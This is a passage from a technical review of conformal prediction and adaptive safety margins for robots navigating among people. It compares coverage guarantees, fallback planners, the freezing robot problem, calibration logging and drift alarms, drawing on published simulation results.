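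In simulation, a stream of pedestrians crossed the robot's route faster than any in training. One-step coverage averaged 81.4 percent with ellipses and 76.7 percent with circles, against a target of 90 percent. The average area over all the tests fell from 0.885 to 0.352 square metres. Coverage was lowest in the middle of the encounter. At step 40 (ten seconds in), it was 74 percent with ellipses and 52 percent with circles. By step 80, it had returned to about 90 percent with both.

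Li, Guo and Li note that they cap the margin's size for navigation, which removes the nominal guarantee, and that errors can change faster than the margin adapts. A circle extends further than an ellipse of the same area only in directions where errors are small, so the gain from using ellipses depends on how much the errors differ by direction. With the same training, ellipses reduced collisions among the crossing pedestrians from 25.5 to 21.4 percent. When people only changed speed, the reduction was 0.8 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs.

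### Using the margin in a learned policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) has no planning constraint to which a margin could be added. Yao and colleagues instead give the policy the adaptive margins as an extra input and use them in a safety constraint during training. Their robot reached its goal in 96.93 percent of runs in familiar simulated crowds. *SoNIC* (2024) combines the same two techniques for navigation among people. With this approach, coverage no longer implies a safe distance, because the policy may steer the robot into the margin.

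Li, Guo and Li retested Yao and colleagues' policy, which succeeded in 97.3 percent of familiar runs but only 70.6 percent of runs among the crossing pedestrians and 69.8 percent of runs where people sped up. Li, Guo and Li's own policy uses ellipses and a training method that puts more weight on rare episodes that go badly. It succeeded in 77.7 percent of the runs with crossing pedestrians and 75.4 percent of those where people sped up.

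Huang, Sharma and colleagues found that a learned policy may ignore the margin. On a simulated highway, they trained a car at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed speeds of up to 50. With the margin as an input to the policy, the car lasted 20.1 seconds on average before a collision or the 40-second limit. Without it, the car lasted 20.3. With a simple switch that handed control to a cautious policy when the forecast plus the margin crossed a threshold, the car lasted 34.9 seconds but drove more slowly. The researchers suspect that the learned policy saw only small margins in training and so never learned what a large one means.

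### Counting only the errors that matter

Other designs change which forecast errors affect the margin. In *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, Shin, Lee and Yang (2025) adjust the margin only for errors that endanger the robot. If a pedestrian unexpectedly turns away from the robot, the forecast was wrong but the margin need not grow. This helps keep margins from growing until every path seems blocked.

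*From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning* replaces the separate margins with a single bound on the whole distance field, which gives the distance from each point in space to the nearest obstacle. Any path that respects the bound is certified safe, however many obstacles there are, so the planner can compare many paths without calibrating each one. But people's reactions to the chosen path would change the distance field.

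### Tests with reacting agents and real robots

| Design | Other agents in the tests | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues: margin for each look-ahead step | A simulated frisbee, which does not react | No |
| Liang and colleagues: multiplied margin | Three simulated obstacles on paths of their own | No |
| Tumu and colleagues: shape and threshold | Eight simulated agents that react to each other | No |
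| Huang, Sharma and colleagues: switch between policies | 50 simulated cars, with no separate measurement of their reactions | A four-legged robot that forecast failures of its own camera tracking |
| Li, Guo and Li: ellipses | 20 simulated pedestrians, whose reaction to the robot the paper does not specify | A demonstration with a wheeled robot |
| Yao and colleagues: margin as an input to a learned policy | Simulated crowds | A robot among sparse and dense crowds |

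People in the real crowds could react to Yao and colleagues' robot, but a successful trip does not show how the margin and people's behavior affected each other. The feedback is easier to see with the four-legged robot, although no other agents were involved. Its camera lost track more often at high speed, so slowing down after a high forecast of failure also changed later errors. Average coverage on the hardest route stayed above the 80 percent target, even at speeds well outside the training data, but the robot repeated each route only three times.

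The best evidence from simulations in which people avoid the robot is the crowd comparison by Huang, Ji and colleagues described earlier. The strict adaptive version covered 91 to 96 percent of the motion.

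## What long-run coverage says about a single episode

Adaptive margins keep the share of misses near the permitted rate over a long stream of forecasts, however people react. A single trip is a short stream. Over N forecasts, the guaranteed average coverage is

1 − α − (α_1 + γ)/(γN),

where α is the permitted miss rate, α_1 the working miss rate at the start and γ the step size. A 10-second trip with 10 steps a second has N = 100. With α = α_1 = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the last term is 0.06, so the guarantee is only 0.89 and allows 11 misses. With γ = 0.05, it is 0.93, or seven misses. It comes within one percentage point of 95 percent after 600 steps with the smaller γ and after 200 with the larger one.

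These figures assume the trip starts with a working rate of 0.05. If the robot carries the rate over from an earlier trip, the guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose the robot has just driven for 50 seconds and made 500 forecasts without a miss. With γ = 0.01, each forecast raised the working rate by 0.0005, so the rate is now 0.30. The guaranteed coverage over the next 100 steps is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.31 = 0.64.

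Dixit and colleagues wanted the robot to keep a safe distance with a chosen probability at every time step. Their theorem bounds the average of these probabilities over all steps, but not how low the probability may fall at any one step.

### Where the misses fall

Suppose close encounters fill five of the 100 steps, or half a second per trip. Every permitted miss can fall within those five steps. With γ = 0.01, the working rate is 0.05 when the encounter begins, and each miss lowers it by 0.0095, so after five misses it is 0.0025. Each of the next 95 covered steps raises it by 0.0005, which brings it back to 0.05 just as the next encounter begins. If the robot has 100 past errors on record, the margin stays finite at all five misses. Coverage can therefore be 95 percent on every trip even if the forecasts miss at every step of every close encounter.

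This can also happen with a larger step size. With γ = 0.05, the quiet steps raise the working rate to 0.24, and five misses again bring it down to 0.0025. Such a pattern is plausible when people react to the robot, because they swerve when it is near, and forecasts tend to fail when someone swerves.

The engineer can keep a separate working rate for close encounters, as long as the robot can tell before each forecast whether it is in one. The long-run guarantee then applies to those steps on their own. But each trip has only five such steps, so it takes 200 trips to collect a thousand.

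### Meeting the target with useless margins

A rule can achieve 95 percent coverage without using any observations of the pedestrian. It repeats a 20-step cycle, with an infinite margin for 19 steps and an empty region for one.

The adaptive rule behaves almost like this when the step size is very large. With α = 0.05 and γ = 20, a covered forecast raises the working rate by 1 and a miss lowers it by 19. Starting from 0.05, one covered forecast raises the rate to 1.05, which makes the region empty, so the next forecast must miss. The rate then falls to −17.95, and the margin is infinite for the next 18 steps, until the rate returns to 0.05. The robot therefore has an ordinary margin on only one step in each cycle of 20.

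For the 100-step trip, this setting has a guarantee of 0.94, higher than the 0.93 and 0.89 for the sensible step sizes. An engineer who chose γ by the formula alone would therefore choose a useless rule. A report that gives a coverage figure should also give the size of the margins and the share of steps at which the planner found a path.

### From steps to trips

If misses were independent and occurred at 5 percent of steps, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of 100-step trips would have none. Misses usually come in clusters, which leaves more trips untouched. With an average of five misses per trip, the share of trips that contain at least one is

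5 / (average number of misses in an affected trip).

If affected trips have ten misses each, half of all trips are affected. If one trip in twenty has a miss at every step, 95 percent of trips have none. The same step coverage is therefore compatible with almost any share of trips without a miss, up to 95 percent, so the engineer has to count trips to find the actual share.

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, report per-step and whole-plan success rates for a simulated robot car that meets an oncoming driver. The driver picks one of five hallways, each only one car wide, and the robot has to work out which. When the robot acted on its best guess, it succeeded in 94 percent of steps but only 59 percent of complete plans.

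### From misses to collisions

When the planner keeps its distance from every margin, a collision requires a miss, but most misses do no harm. The proof by Dixit and colleagues starts from the identity

P(safe) = P(covered) + P(missed) × P(safe, given a miss)

and drops the second term, because nothing is known about it in advance.

We can estimate from data how often a miss brings a person within the safe distance. If one miss in 50 does, five misses per trip cause 0.1 such events on average, so at most one trip in ten has one. But the estimate has to come from the situations in which the misses occur. If all five happen in close encounters, where one miss in five might bring someone too close, the average is one event per trip.

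### Guarantees for a whole trip

The union bound turns per-step guarantees into a guarantee for the whole trip. For 95 percent coverage of a 100-step trip, each step is allowed a miss rate of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A finite margin then requires at least 0.9995/0.0005 = 1,999 calibration episodes. With exactly 1,999, the margin equals the largest calibration error.

The steps need not share the budget equally. Liang and colleagues prove the bound for a planner that uses a different confidence level at each step. An unequal split could give more of the budget to steps where space is tight, but it cannot reduce the number of episodes, because at least one step must have a rate of 0.0005 or less. The theorem also requires a guarantee for each separate step, which long-run coverage does not provide.

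Each run in Lindemann and colleagues' driving simulation had 60 planning steps. Because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, they divided the permitted failure rate of 0.05 by 30 instead of 60, which made each step's margin the second-largest calibration error for that step. The rates for all 60 steps add up to 0.10, so the union bound gives 90 percent coverage for a complete run. In the tests, the one-step-ahead margins held in 99.985 percent of cases, compared with the required 99.83 percent.

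The union bound is loose when misses cluster, because it counts an episode with ten misses ten times. Scoring each episode by its largest error avoids this and needs only 19 episodes for a finite margin at 95 percent coverage. But forecasts get less accurate further ahead, so the margin is too wide for the early steps. If errors reach 0.1 metres one step ahead and 1 metre twenty steps ahead, the largest error nearly always comes at the last step, and the robot has to keep a margin of 1 metre at every step.

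Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore give each step a weight v_t and use the score

max(v_1 × error_1, …, v_T × error_T)

for an episode of T steps. If C is the calibrated bound on this score, the margin for step t is C/v_t. With a weight ten times as large for the first step as for the last, the margins in the example are 0.1 and 1 metre.

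An optimization finds the weights that minimize C. It uses a separate part of the calibration data, because fitting the weights to the same episodes would make their scores smaller than those of new episodes. With simulated pedestrians, forecasts 20 steps ahead and a target of 95 percent, the method covered 95.6 percent of whole trajectories on average. It used 50 episodes for the weights and 596 for the bound. The union bound covered 99.5 percent, with much larger margins. The gain was smaller for the altitude of a simulated fighter jet, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to fewer extreme errors. The union bound depends on the most extreme errors, so long tails widen its margins.

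*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) offers the same two ways to check a controller over many steps, since errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. It also uses an independent sample of starting states, so that the final probability accounts for uncertainty about where the robot starts.

The score has to match the way the robot plans. If the robot carries out a whole plan made at the start, the score must include errors at every look-ahead distance. If it replans at every step, the proof by Lindemann and colleagues needs only the errors one step ahead, of which there are 100 on the 10-second trip. These errors are small, but the proof assumes that a safe plan exists at every step, and the robot needs the margins for longer look-ahead distances to avoid driving into a spot where no safe plan exists.

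These scores define what counts as a miss over a whole episode. They don't account for how other agents react to the robot, so the calibration episodes must still come from the behavior the robot will meet.

### One update per trip

The adaptive rule can also treat the whole trip as a single forecast. The robot keeps one margin throughout, counts the trip as bad if any step misses, and updates the working rate afterwards. The counting argument applies without change, so among M trips the number of bad ones is at most

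αM + (α_1 + γ)/γ.

With α = α_1 = γ = 0.05, at most 52 of 1,000 trips are bad, even if people respond to every change. For this bound to hold, when the rule calls for an infinite margin, the robot must either use a margin that no error can exceed or stay parked.

The long-run coverage bound does not limit the risk of the next trip. The car that switches maneuvers kept exactly 90 percent coverage with one update per crossing, but an engineer who saw its margin shrink to 0.65 metres would have known that the margin would be too small for the next crossing.

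### Adjusting decisions instead of margins

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, remove the prediction region altogether. A single number λ sets how boldly the robot acts, with lower values for more caution. After each step, the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

λ_next = λ + η(ε − loss),

where ε is the permitted average loss and η the step size. The robot becomes more cautious only when its own decision turns out badly. A wrong forecast for a pedestrian on the far side of the square has no effect.

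After t steps, the average loss is at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

This holds for any sequence of events, including people's reactions, provided that decisions are "eventually safe". As with the margin rule, this means that whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be within the permitted level. K can be greater than 1 because a robot cannot stop or turn instantly. If K is 10 and λ starts five step sizes above λ_safe, the bound for a 100-step trip with ε = 0.05 is 0.20.

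The "eventually safe" condition now contains the assumption about people. A prediction region always meets this condition, because it can include the whole space. For a decision, Lekeufack and colleagues note that showing a safe option exists requires knowledge of the application. Stopping, for example, may not be safe, because a stopped robot can still be in the way of someone looking at a phone.

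The controller was tested on one crowded scene from a public set of drone videos. The loss in this test was the negative distance to the nearest person, so the target was an average distance of at least two metres.

| Planner | Average distance (m) | Closest distance (m) | Collision | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 4.06 | 0.16 | yes | 8.6 |
| Controller, η = 50 | 3.30 | 0.61 | yes | 20.0 |
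| Controller, η = 1,000 | 3.60 | 1.27 | no | 16.2 |
| Always cautious | 6.29 | 2.27 | no | never arrived |

Even the planner that ignored people met the target, because the robot spent most of the trip far from anyone. The controller avoided collisions at the three larger step sizes but not at the smallest. A loss of 1 when the robot comes within the safe distance of a person and 0 otherwise would suit the purpose better, although it would still be averaged.

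The planner with adaptive prediction regions collided at all three of its settings. One cause of collisions was that the pedestrians were replayed from the recording and could not react to the robot, so they sometimes walked into it when it stood still.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that uses calibration data and bounds the expected loss of the next decision. If each case is a whole episode and the loss is 1 when the robot comes too close, this bounds the probability that the robot comes too close in the next episode. This version requires knowing what loss each recorded episode would have had at every other value of λ, which only a simulator can supply when people react to the robot. The loss must also never fall as λ rises, and a planner that switches maneuvers can violate this.

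*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the online version to several agents that each forecast the others' motion. The guarantee is again an average over a long horizon.

### A guarantee for each time step

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, argue that an average of this kind is too weak for robots among people, and aim for a safety probability at every step. They use a control barrier function based on the squared distance between robot and person, and require a safety value calculated from this function to stay at or above zero. The robot calculates this value from a forecast of the person's next action, so the value contains an error.

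Conformal risk control bounds an expected loss instead of a miss rate. The loss here is the amount by which the error exceeds a margin λ, or zero if it does not. The method chooses λ so that the expected loss is at most a + β, where β accounts for the difference between calibration and deployment. By Markov's inequality, the error then exceeds λ + z with probability at most (a + β)/z. With a = 0.01, a 99 percent guarantee that the error stays within λ + z requires z to be at least 1. The paper's online algorithm restricts the robot's commands by λ alone.

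Even a valid 99 percent guarantee per step would be weak over a whole trip. The test in which one person walks toward the robot lasts 80 steps, so the union bound guarantees only a 20 percent probability across all of them. The theorem also assumes that the robot starts each step in a safe state, so it provides no guarantee after a violation.

| Simulated test and method | Collisions (%) | Safety violations (%) | Goal reached (%) |
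|---|---|---|---|
| One person: no margin | 16.0 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| One person: fixed margin | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| One person: margin adjusted to the situation | 2.0 | 15.0 | 78.0 |
| Crowd: no margin | 38.8 | 81.4 | 96.4 |
| Crowd: fixed margin | 10.2 | 49.0 | 31.6 |
| Crowd: margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0 | 53.2 | 84.8 |

The adjusted margin gave by far the best combination of safety and progress. In the crowd, safety violations were almost 18 times as common as collisions, so neither figure can be used in place of the other. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot does not quite meet the 99 percent target, because a neural network estimates the margin during the trip.

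β accounts for pedestrians' reactions to the robot. Calibration uses simulated trips under an initial robot policy, and the resulting margins then change that policy. The model of human behavior comes from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. The theory allows a model that responds to the robot, but these tests don't use one, so β, which is hard to calculate, has to account for the difference between how pedestrians behave with and without a robot.

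### Calibrating up to the first mistake

Lidard and colleagues obtain a guarantee for whole episodes in tasks where the robot can ask for help. A model assigns a confidence to each possible human intention, and the robot keeps every action whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If one action remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks the person, who reveals the intention.

An episode's score is the lowest confidence that the correct action received at any step. The threshold comes from 400 calibration scenarios. With 99 percent probability, calibration produces a threshold that keeps the correct action among the candidates at every step in at least 85 percent of new episodes. In the hallway test, 86 percent of plans succeeded and the robot asked for help in 27 percent. An earlier method based on ordinary conformal prediction succeeded in 87 percent but asked for help in 58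 percent.

This avoids the circular dependence that arises with safety margins. Changing the threshold changes how often the robot asks for help, but as long as every action is correct, the robot moves the same way whether or not it asks. Calibration episodes with only correct actions therefore represent the robot's behavior under every threshold, up to its first mistake. A mistake can lead to situations that calibration never covered, and Lidard and colleagues treat the rest of the episode as having no guarantee. To bound another risk, such as how often the robot asks for help, they add the 15 percent to the limit for that risk.

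The argument requires a cooperative person who behaves the same whether or not the robot asks. It does not apply to a planner with a margin, because a pedestrian sees a different path for each margin, and none of those paths is the correct one.

### An average without a model, or a trip with one

Long-run coverage is useful because it holds even in a square where nobody has measured how people react. A guarantee for the next trip fails without warning if its assumption is wrong, for example if the engineer sets κ too low. Lekeufack and colleagues add that covering all outcomes at once is hard and, for many decisions, unnecessary.

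Cleaveland and colleagues consider guarantees that hold only in the long run insufficient for self-driving cars. A pedestrian crossing the street is exposed to one trip, and good coverage on last month's trips does not protect them if the forecast misses on this one. Average coverage is more useful to a fleet operator who wants to limit total incidents, provided it is computed over trips or near-collisions instead of time steps.

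A guarantee per episode is still an average over episodes. Suppose one trip in ten passes a school, half of those trips have a miss, and no other trips do. Coverage per episode is then 95 percent overall but 50 percent on trips past the school. The engineer can calibrate forecasts for those trips separately if there are enough of them.

An engineer can also combine the two approaches. If the robot resets its working rate and stored errors before every trip, the adaptive rule, including its adjustments, is one frozen policy, so the engineer can count bad trips directly, as with a frozen margin. If 59 trips in a row have no near-collision, the share of trips without one is at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Dixit and colleagues use only errors from the current trip, so their planner already suits this test. If the robot carries its margin from trip to trip, the next trip follows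 a new policy and the count no longer applies.

The table compares the guarantees, assuming that the planner always finds a path. "Clean" means without a miss.

| Method | What the guarantee averages over | Assumption about reactions | Meaning for the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration with an episode score or union bound (Cleaveland and colleagues, Lindemann and colleagues) | Calibration samples and new episodes | The robot's plan does not change others' motion | Clean with probability at least 1 − α |
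| Frozen policy, calibrated or checked on its own episodes | New episodes, except with probability δ | People may react, but their behavior under this policy stays the same | Clean with probability at least 1 − α |
| Repeated recalibration (Binny and Dixit) | None until the margin is frozen | Loop gain below 1, for convergence | None until fresh episodes confirm the margin |
| Recalibration with an allowance (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | New episodes under the new policy, except with probability δ | The reaction is no stronger than κ allows | Clean with probability at least 1 − α, even on the first trip with a new margin |
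| Simulated response, with an episode score | Simulated episodes | Real people react like the simulated ones | Clean with probability at least 1 − α |
| Reweighted episodes (Kuipers and colleagues) | Calibration samples and new episodes | The same command provokes the same response under both policies | Clean with probability at least 1 − α |
| Adaptive margin, updated each step (Dixit and colleagues) | Time steps | None, if no error can exceed the largest margin | A limit on the number of misses, often too loose to help |
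| Adaptive margin, updated each trip | Trips | None, if no error can exceed the largest margin | None |
| Conformal decision theory (Lekeufack and colleagues) | Time steps | Caution leads to low loss within K steps, whatever people do | A limit on average loss, loose for short trips |
| Conformal risk control (Gonzales and colleagues) | Possible human actions at one step | People behave nearly as in the calibration model | A probability for each step, which shrinks quickly over a trip |
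| Sequence-level risk calibration (Lidard and colleagues) | New episodes, except with probability δ | People behave as in calibration until the robot's first mistake | The correct action stays available throughout, with probability at least 1 − α |

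## What to do when the margin leaves no safe plan

Most of the guarantees compared above assume that the planner finds a plan that respects the margin. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly limit their main theorem to cases where the optimization has a solution at every time step. If a step has no solution, the robot must still act, and the theorem does not cover what it does.

If the planner finds no feasible plan at some point in a fraction f of episodes, a whole episode is still safe with probability at least 1 − α − f, provided that the 1 − α coverage holds over all episodes, including those where the planner fails. With α = 0.1 and failures in 4 percent of episodes, the bound is 86 percent. This guarantee is much weaker for a robot like the simulated drone that dodged a frisbee, which had no feasible plan in almost a fifth of its runs.

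### How a corridor closes

Suppose a robot and a person, each 0.4 metres in radius, meet in a corridor 3 metres wide. The forecast places the person walking along one wall, with their center 0.4 metres from it. The robot can keep its own center at most 2.6 metres from that wall, which leaves 2.2 metres between the centers. The two bodies touch when their centers are 0.8 metres apart, so the largest margin at which the robot can still pass is 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4 metres. If the forecast places the person in the middle of the corridor, the largest margin is 0.3 metres.

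An adaptive margin can exceed this limit after a single miss. Under the earlier rule that moves the margin directly, with a step size of 0.5 metres and α = 0.1, one miss raises a margin of 1.0 metre to 1.45. The planner then requires 2.25 metres between the centres, but the corridor allows at most 2.2. Waiting against the opposite wall also violates the constraint, because the person will pass 2.2 metres away. The robot could satisfy it only by backing out of the corridor ahead of the person.

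Fixed margins cause this problem less often. Lindemann and colleagues argue that the margin for a given moment usually shrinks as that moment approaches, so a robot with a feasible plan will usually find another. They warn that it may not find one if it looks only a short way ahead. But looking further ahead requires wider margins. In the *Safe-Ballbot* simulations (Vu and Nguyen, 2026), a robot balancing on a ball needed a margin of 18 centimetres for forecasts one second ahead and 61 centimetres for forecasts 2.5 seconds ahead. With these margins, a robot could plan to pass the person in the middle of the corridor one second from now, but not 2.5 seconds from now.

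Liang and colleagues therefore lower the required confidence for more distant steps. Their robot carries out only the first segment of each plan, where the required confidence is highest, and then replans. This keeps more plans feasible, but the robot may enter a corridor that closes as it gets nearer to the later steps and they require higher confidence.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

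Better forecasts of each person do not solve the problem of having no safe plan. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking toward the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even a planner given each person's exact path would find no gap, although the people would have opened one for the robot. In one cafeteria run, a robot whose planner did not account for people making room swerved so far that it hit a wall. *Frozone* (2020) also describes freezing as hard to avoid above a certain crowd density unless people cooperate.

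The alternative is to forecast the robot and the people together, giving low probability to combinations of paths that bring any two of them too close. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this over 488 runs in a university cafeteria for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner that did. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator. However, an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot for safety, and the researchers say this probably influenced the crowd.

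Cooperation can also inflate the calibrated margin, because a person who makes room for the robot departs from the forecast. Suppose the forecaster expects someone to walk down the middle of the corridor, but they step 0.7 metres aside to let the robot through. This leaves a metre of free space between them and the robot, but the forecast error is 0.7 metres. If most people do this, calibration produces a margin of 0.7 metres, well above the 0.3-metre limit for the robot to plan a pass. The robot then waits outside, people walk straight on, and the errors fall to, say, 0.2 metres. Once the margin is reset to 0.2 metres, the robot enters again and people step aside again.

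The margin never settles in this corridor. Freezing it at 0.7 metres gives valid coverage, because the robot needs only 0.2 metres while it waits, but the robot never gets through while anyone is in the middle of the corridor. The engineer therefore has to measure progress as well as coverage. A forecaster that predicts the sidestep could solve the problem, as could a score that ignores errors where the person ends up farther from the robot than forecast.

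### Comparing the fallbacks

The table shows what each common fallback would do in the corridor if the margin jumped from 1.0 to 1.45 metres while the person walked along the wall.

| Fallback | What the robot does | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the last feasible plan | Passes as planned | The old one, if it covered the whole plan |
| Brake | Stops near the opposite wall | None, unless the stopped robot keeps the required distance |
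| Switch to a backup controller | Tries slower or turning paths and checks each one | The usual one, if a path passes the check |
| Relax the constraint at a cost | Passes with an effective margin of 1.4 metres | The coverage of a 1.4-metre margin |
| Keep earlier forecasts in the constraint | Passes, because the old plan remains allowed | The full one, if people behave as in calibration |

Vu and Nguyen reuse the previous plan, with its original timing, when the solver fails to find a new one. That plan satisfied the margins for the forecast it was based on. But if the solver failed because someone turned unexpectedly, the old forecast is more likely than usual to be wrong. The plan also ends after 2.5 seconds.

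Braking takes time and space, and *KEPT* (2026) points out that earlier conformal planners leave braking distance out of the planning condition. Vu and Nguyen's robot has to lean back to slow down, and its maximum planned deceleration is 0.26 metres per second squared. From its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, it needs at least 1.9 seconds and 0.48 metres to stop. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a stopped robot in a dense crowd may also lose track of its position, because people can block every landmark it needs.

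Relaxing the constraint means adding a slack variable, the amount by which the plan may violate the constraint, and penalizing it heavily in the objective function. Lindemann and colleagues did this in their driving simulation because the planner's model of the car did not match the simulator's. Their result of one safety violation in 100 runs therefore comes from a planner that was allowed to violate its constraint. Vu and Nguyen treat any nonzero slack as a warning and count how often it occurs.

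Using slack may reduce coverage only slightly. If 90 of 100 calibration errors are below 1.45 metres and 88 are below 1.4, the relaxed plan in the corridor lowers coverage by about two percentage points. But these shares are averages over all situations, and the planner uses slack mainly in tight ones, where people may react more strongly.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, combine several fallbacks. Their planner treats the margins as a soft penalty, and a separate check then tests whether the resulting path respects them in full. If it does not, the robot checks a set of prepared maneuvers that hold, slow down or turn while braking. If all of these fail too, it brakes as hard as its limits allow and records the step as uncertified. The share of time steps at which the robot comes too close to someone is then at most

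α + start-up term + share of uncertified steps + share of steps with an untracked person.

If α = 0.1, 4 percent of steps are uncertified and 1 percent involve an untracked person, the bound is 15 percent plus the start-up term. That term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln T over T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The bound holds however people react, but only as a long-run average. Guo and colleagues do not report how often their robot had no certified action, so their results do not show how large the bound was in practice.

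In a simulated crowd of eight people moving in all directions, a planner that used adaptive margins as constraints reached its goal in only 20 percent of runs, because large margins repeatedly left it without a plan. Guo and colleagues' planner reached the goal in every run and took about 29 seconds, compared with 59 for the first planner, but it collided in 20 percent of runs rather than 10 percent. Leaving out the check saved two seconds and reduced the average closest distance from 0.56 to 0.52 metres, a difference within the variation between runs.

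### Planners that stay feasible

Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, designed a planner that always has a plan if it has one at the start. This property is called recursive feasibility. Their robot plans to the end of its mission at every step and keeps all earlier forecasts. If ŷ_{t|s} is the position forecast at time s for time t, and r_{t|s} is its margin, the planned position x_t must satisfy

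‖x_t − ŷ_{t|s}‖ ≥ d + r_{t|s} for at least one s up to the present.

A new forecast adds an alternative without removing any, so a plan that satisfied the constraint a moment ago still satisfies it. The robot can keep following that plan if it finds nothing better.

This is safe only if all the margins hold at once. Stamouli and colleagues ensure this with a weighted episode score similar to the one Cleaveland and colleagues use. The Stamouli score differs in that it covers every forecast in the episode and divides each error by the largest error for the same pair of times in the training data.

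They tested the method on missions of 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds, among three simulated pedestrians. The regions covered 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, against a target of 90 percent. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, since the upper bound in Lindemann and colleagues' survey implies that coverage with 610 calibration episodes should average at most about 90.2 percent. In the one comparison run they describe, the earlier planner by Lindemann and colleagues had no feasible plan at the second step, while the new planner had one at every step.

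Two forecasts for the same moment can be so far apart that their unsafe areas do not overlap, in which case the constraint leaves the whole space free. The person cannot be in both places, so at least one forecast must have missed. Such cases fall within the permitted 10 percent, but the robot can detect them and should slow down.

The harder requirement is a feasible plan at the start, when the margins for the end of the trip are widest. In Lindemann and colleagues' 30-second driving test, no feasible plan existed for the whole trip.

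Stamouli and colleagues assume that the robot's position does not change how other agents move, and leave cases where it does for future work. They note that *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023), which also uses past forecasts to keep its planner feasible, makes the same assumption.

However, the proof of feasibility does not use this assumption. The old plan remains allowed whatever people do, because the earlier forecasts stay in the constraint. Only the coverage depends on people behaving as they did in calibration. An engineer could therefore freeze the whole planner, check coverage on episodes run with that planner, and have both feasibility and coverage when people react to the robot, though neither paper tests this.

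### Fallback episodes belong in the calibration data

People react when a robot brakes or backs away, as they do when it drives past, so the fallback is part of the policy π. Binny and Dixit collect their calibration episodes with the planner deployed, which is right only if the engineer also keeps the episodes in which the planner failed.

Suppose the robot uses its fallback in 20 of 100 episodes, with a miss rate of 35 percent in those and 5 percent in the rest. An engineer who discards the 20 as failed runs will measure a miss rate of 5 percent, but the true rate is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 5 = 11 percent. An engineer can easily do this by accident. Trautman and colleagues attempted about 800 cafeteria runs and collected 488, and a calibration set built that way could leave out more than a third of the robot's encounters.

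Switching to a fallback can also make the response curve T(r) jump. In the corridor, the robot passes at a margin of 1.39 metres and brakes at 1.41, and people may respond very differently to passing and braking. If they do, a loop gain κ measured while the robot was passing does not apply to the switch to braking.

### What to log and when a calibration expires

The log should include every forecast and the margin in force when the robot made it, because recomputing them later with newer software gives the wrong scores. Guo and colleagues store the forecasts and margins with the identity of each tracked person, and they count lost tracks separately. Without that separate count, people who disappear from view drop out of the data, and they may be the ones who moved unexpectedly. The log should also include the actual positions, the amount of slack, each solver failure, the fallback used,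 the software versions, the speed limit, the site and the crowd density.

A calibration stops being valid when something changes the scores or people's behavior.

| Change | Why the old calibration no longer applies |
|---|---|
| New forecaster | The same motion gives different errors, and the robot plans different paths |
| New planner, margin or fallback | People respond to different driving |
| New speed limit | People keep a different distance and have less or more time to react |
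| New site | Walls and exits change where people go |
| Different crowd | People have more or less room to step aside |
| New appearance, or no operator nearby | People notice the robot more or less often |

Rescoring old episodes with a new forecaster corrects the errors but not people's responses to the new paths. A new site can also change the margin considerably, even when nothing reacts to the robot. When Vu and Nguyen confined their simulated obstacles to an arena, the margin for 2.5 seconds ahead rose from 61 to 72 centimetres. The robot's appearance matters too. Cafeteria visitors hardly noticed Trautman and colleagues' first robot in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

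### Setting an alarm

Some changes happen without the engineer's knowledge, so the robot also needs an alarm on its miss count. At the permitted miss rate of 10 percent, 100 independent episodes contain 10 misses on average. Seventeen or more occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, which makes 17 a reasonable threshold. If the true miss rate has doubled to 20 percent, the alarm goes off in about 81 percent of 100-episode batches. At 15 percent, it goes off in only about a third.

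The 2 percent figure assumes that the margin's true miss rate is exactly 10 percent. If the margin is computed from 100 calibration episodes with the ordinary rank formula, the chance of a false alarm is about 7 percent, because the true miss rate may be above 10 percent due to chance variation in the calibration sample. Raising the threshold to 20 misses brings the chance of a false alarm back to about 2 percent.

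Even with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm per batch, a car that makes 200 crossings a week will have one about every 24 weeks. Checking the last 100 episodes after every crossing would produce more false alarms. The episodes also have to be independent, which a hundred crossings through the same football crowd would not be.

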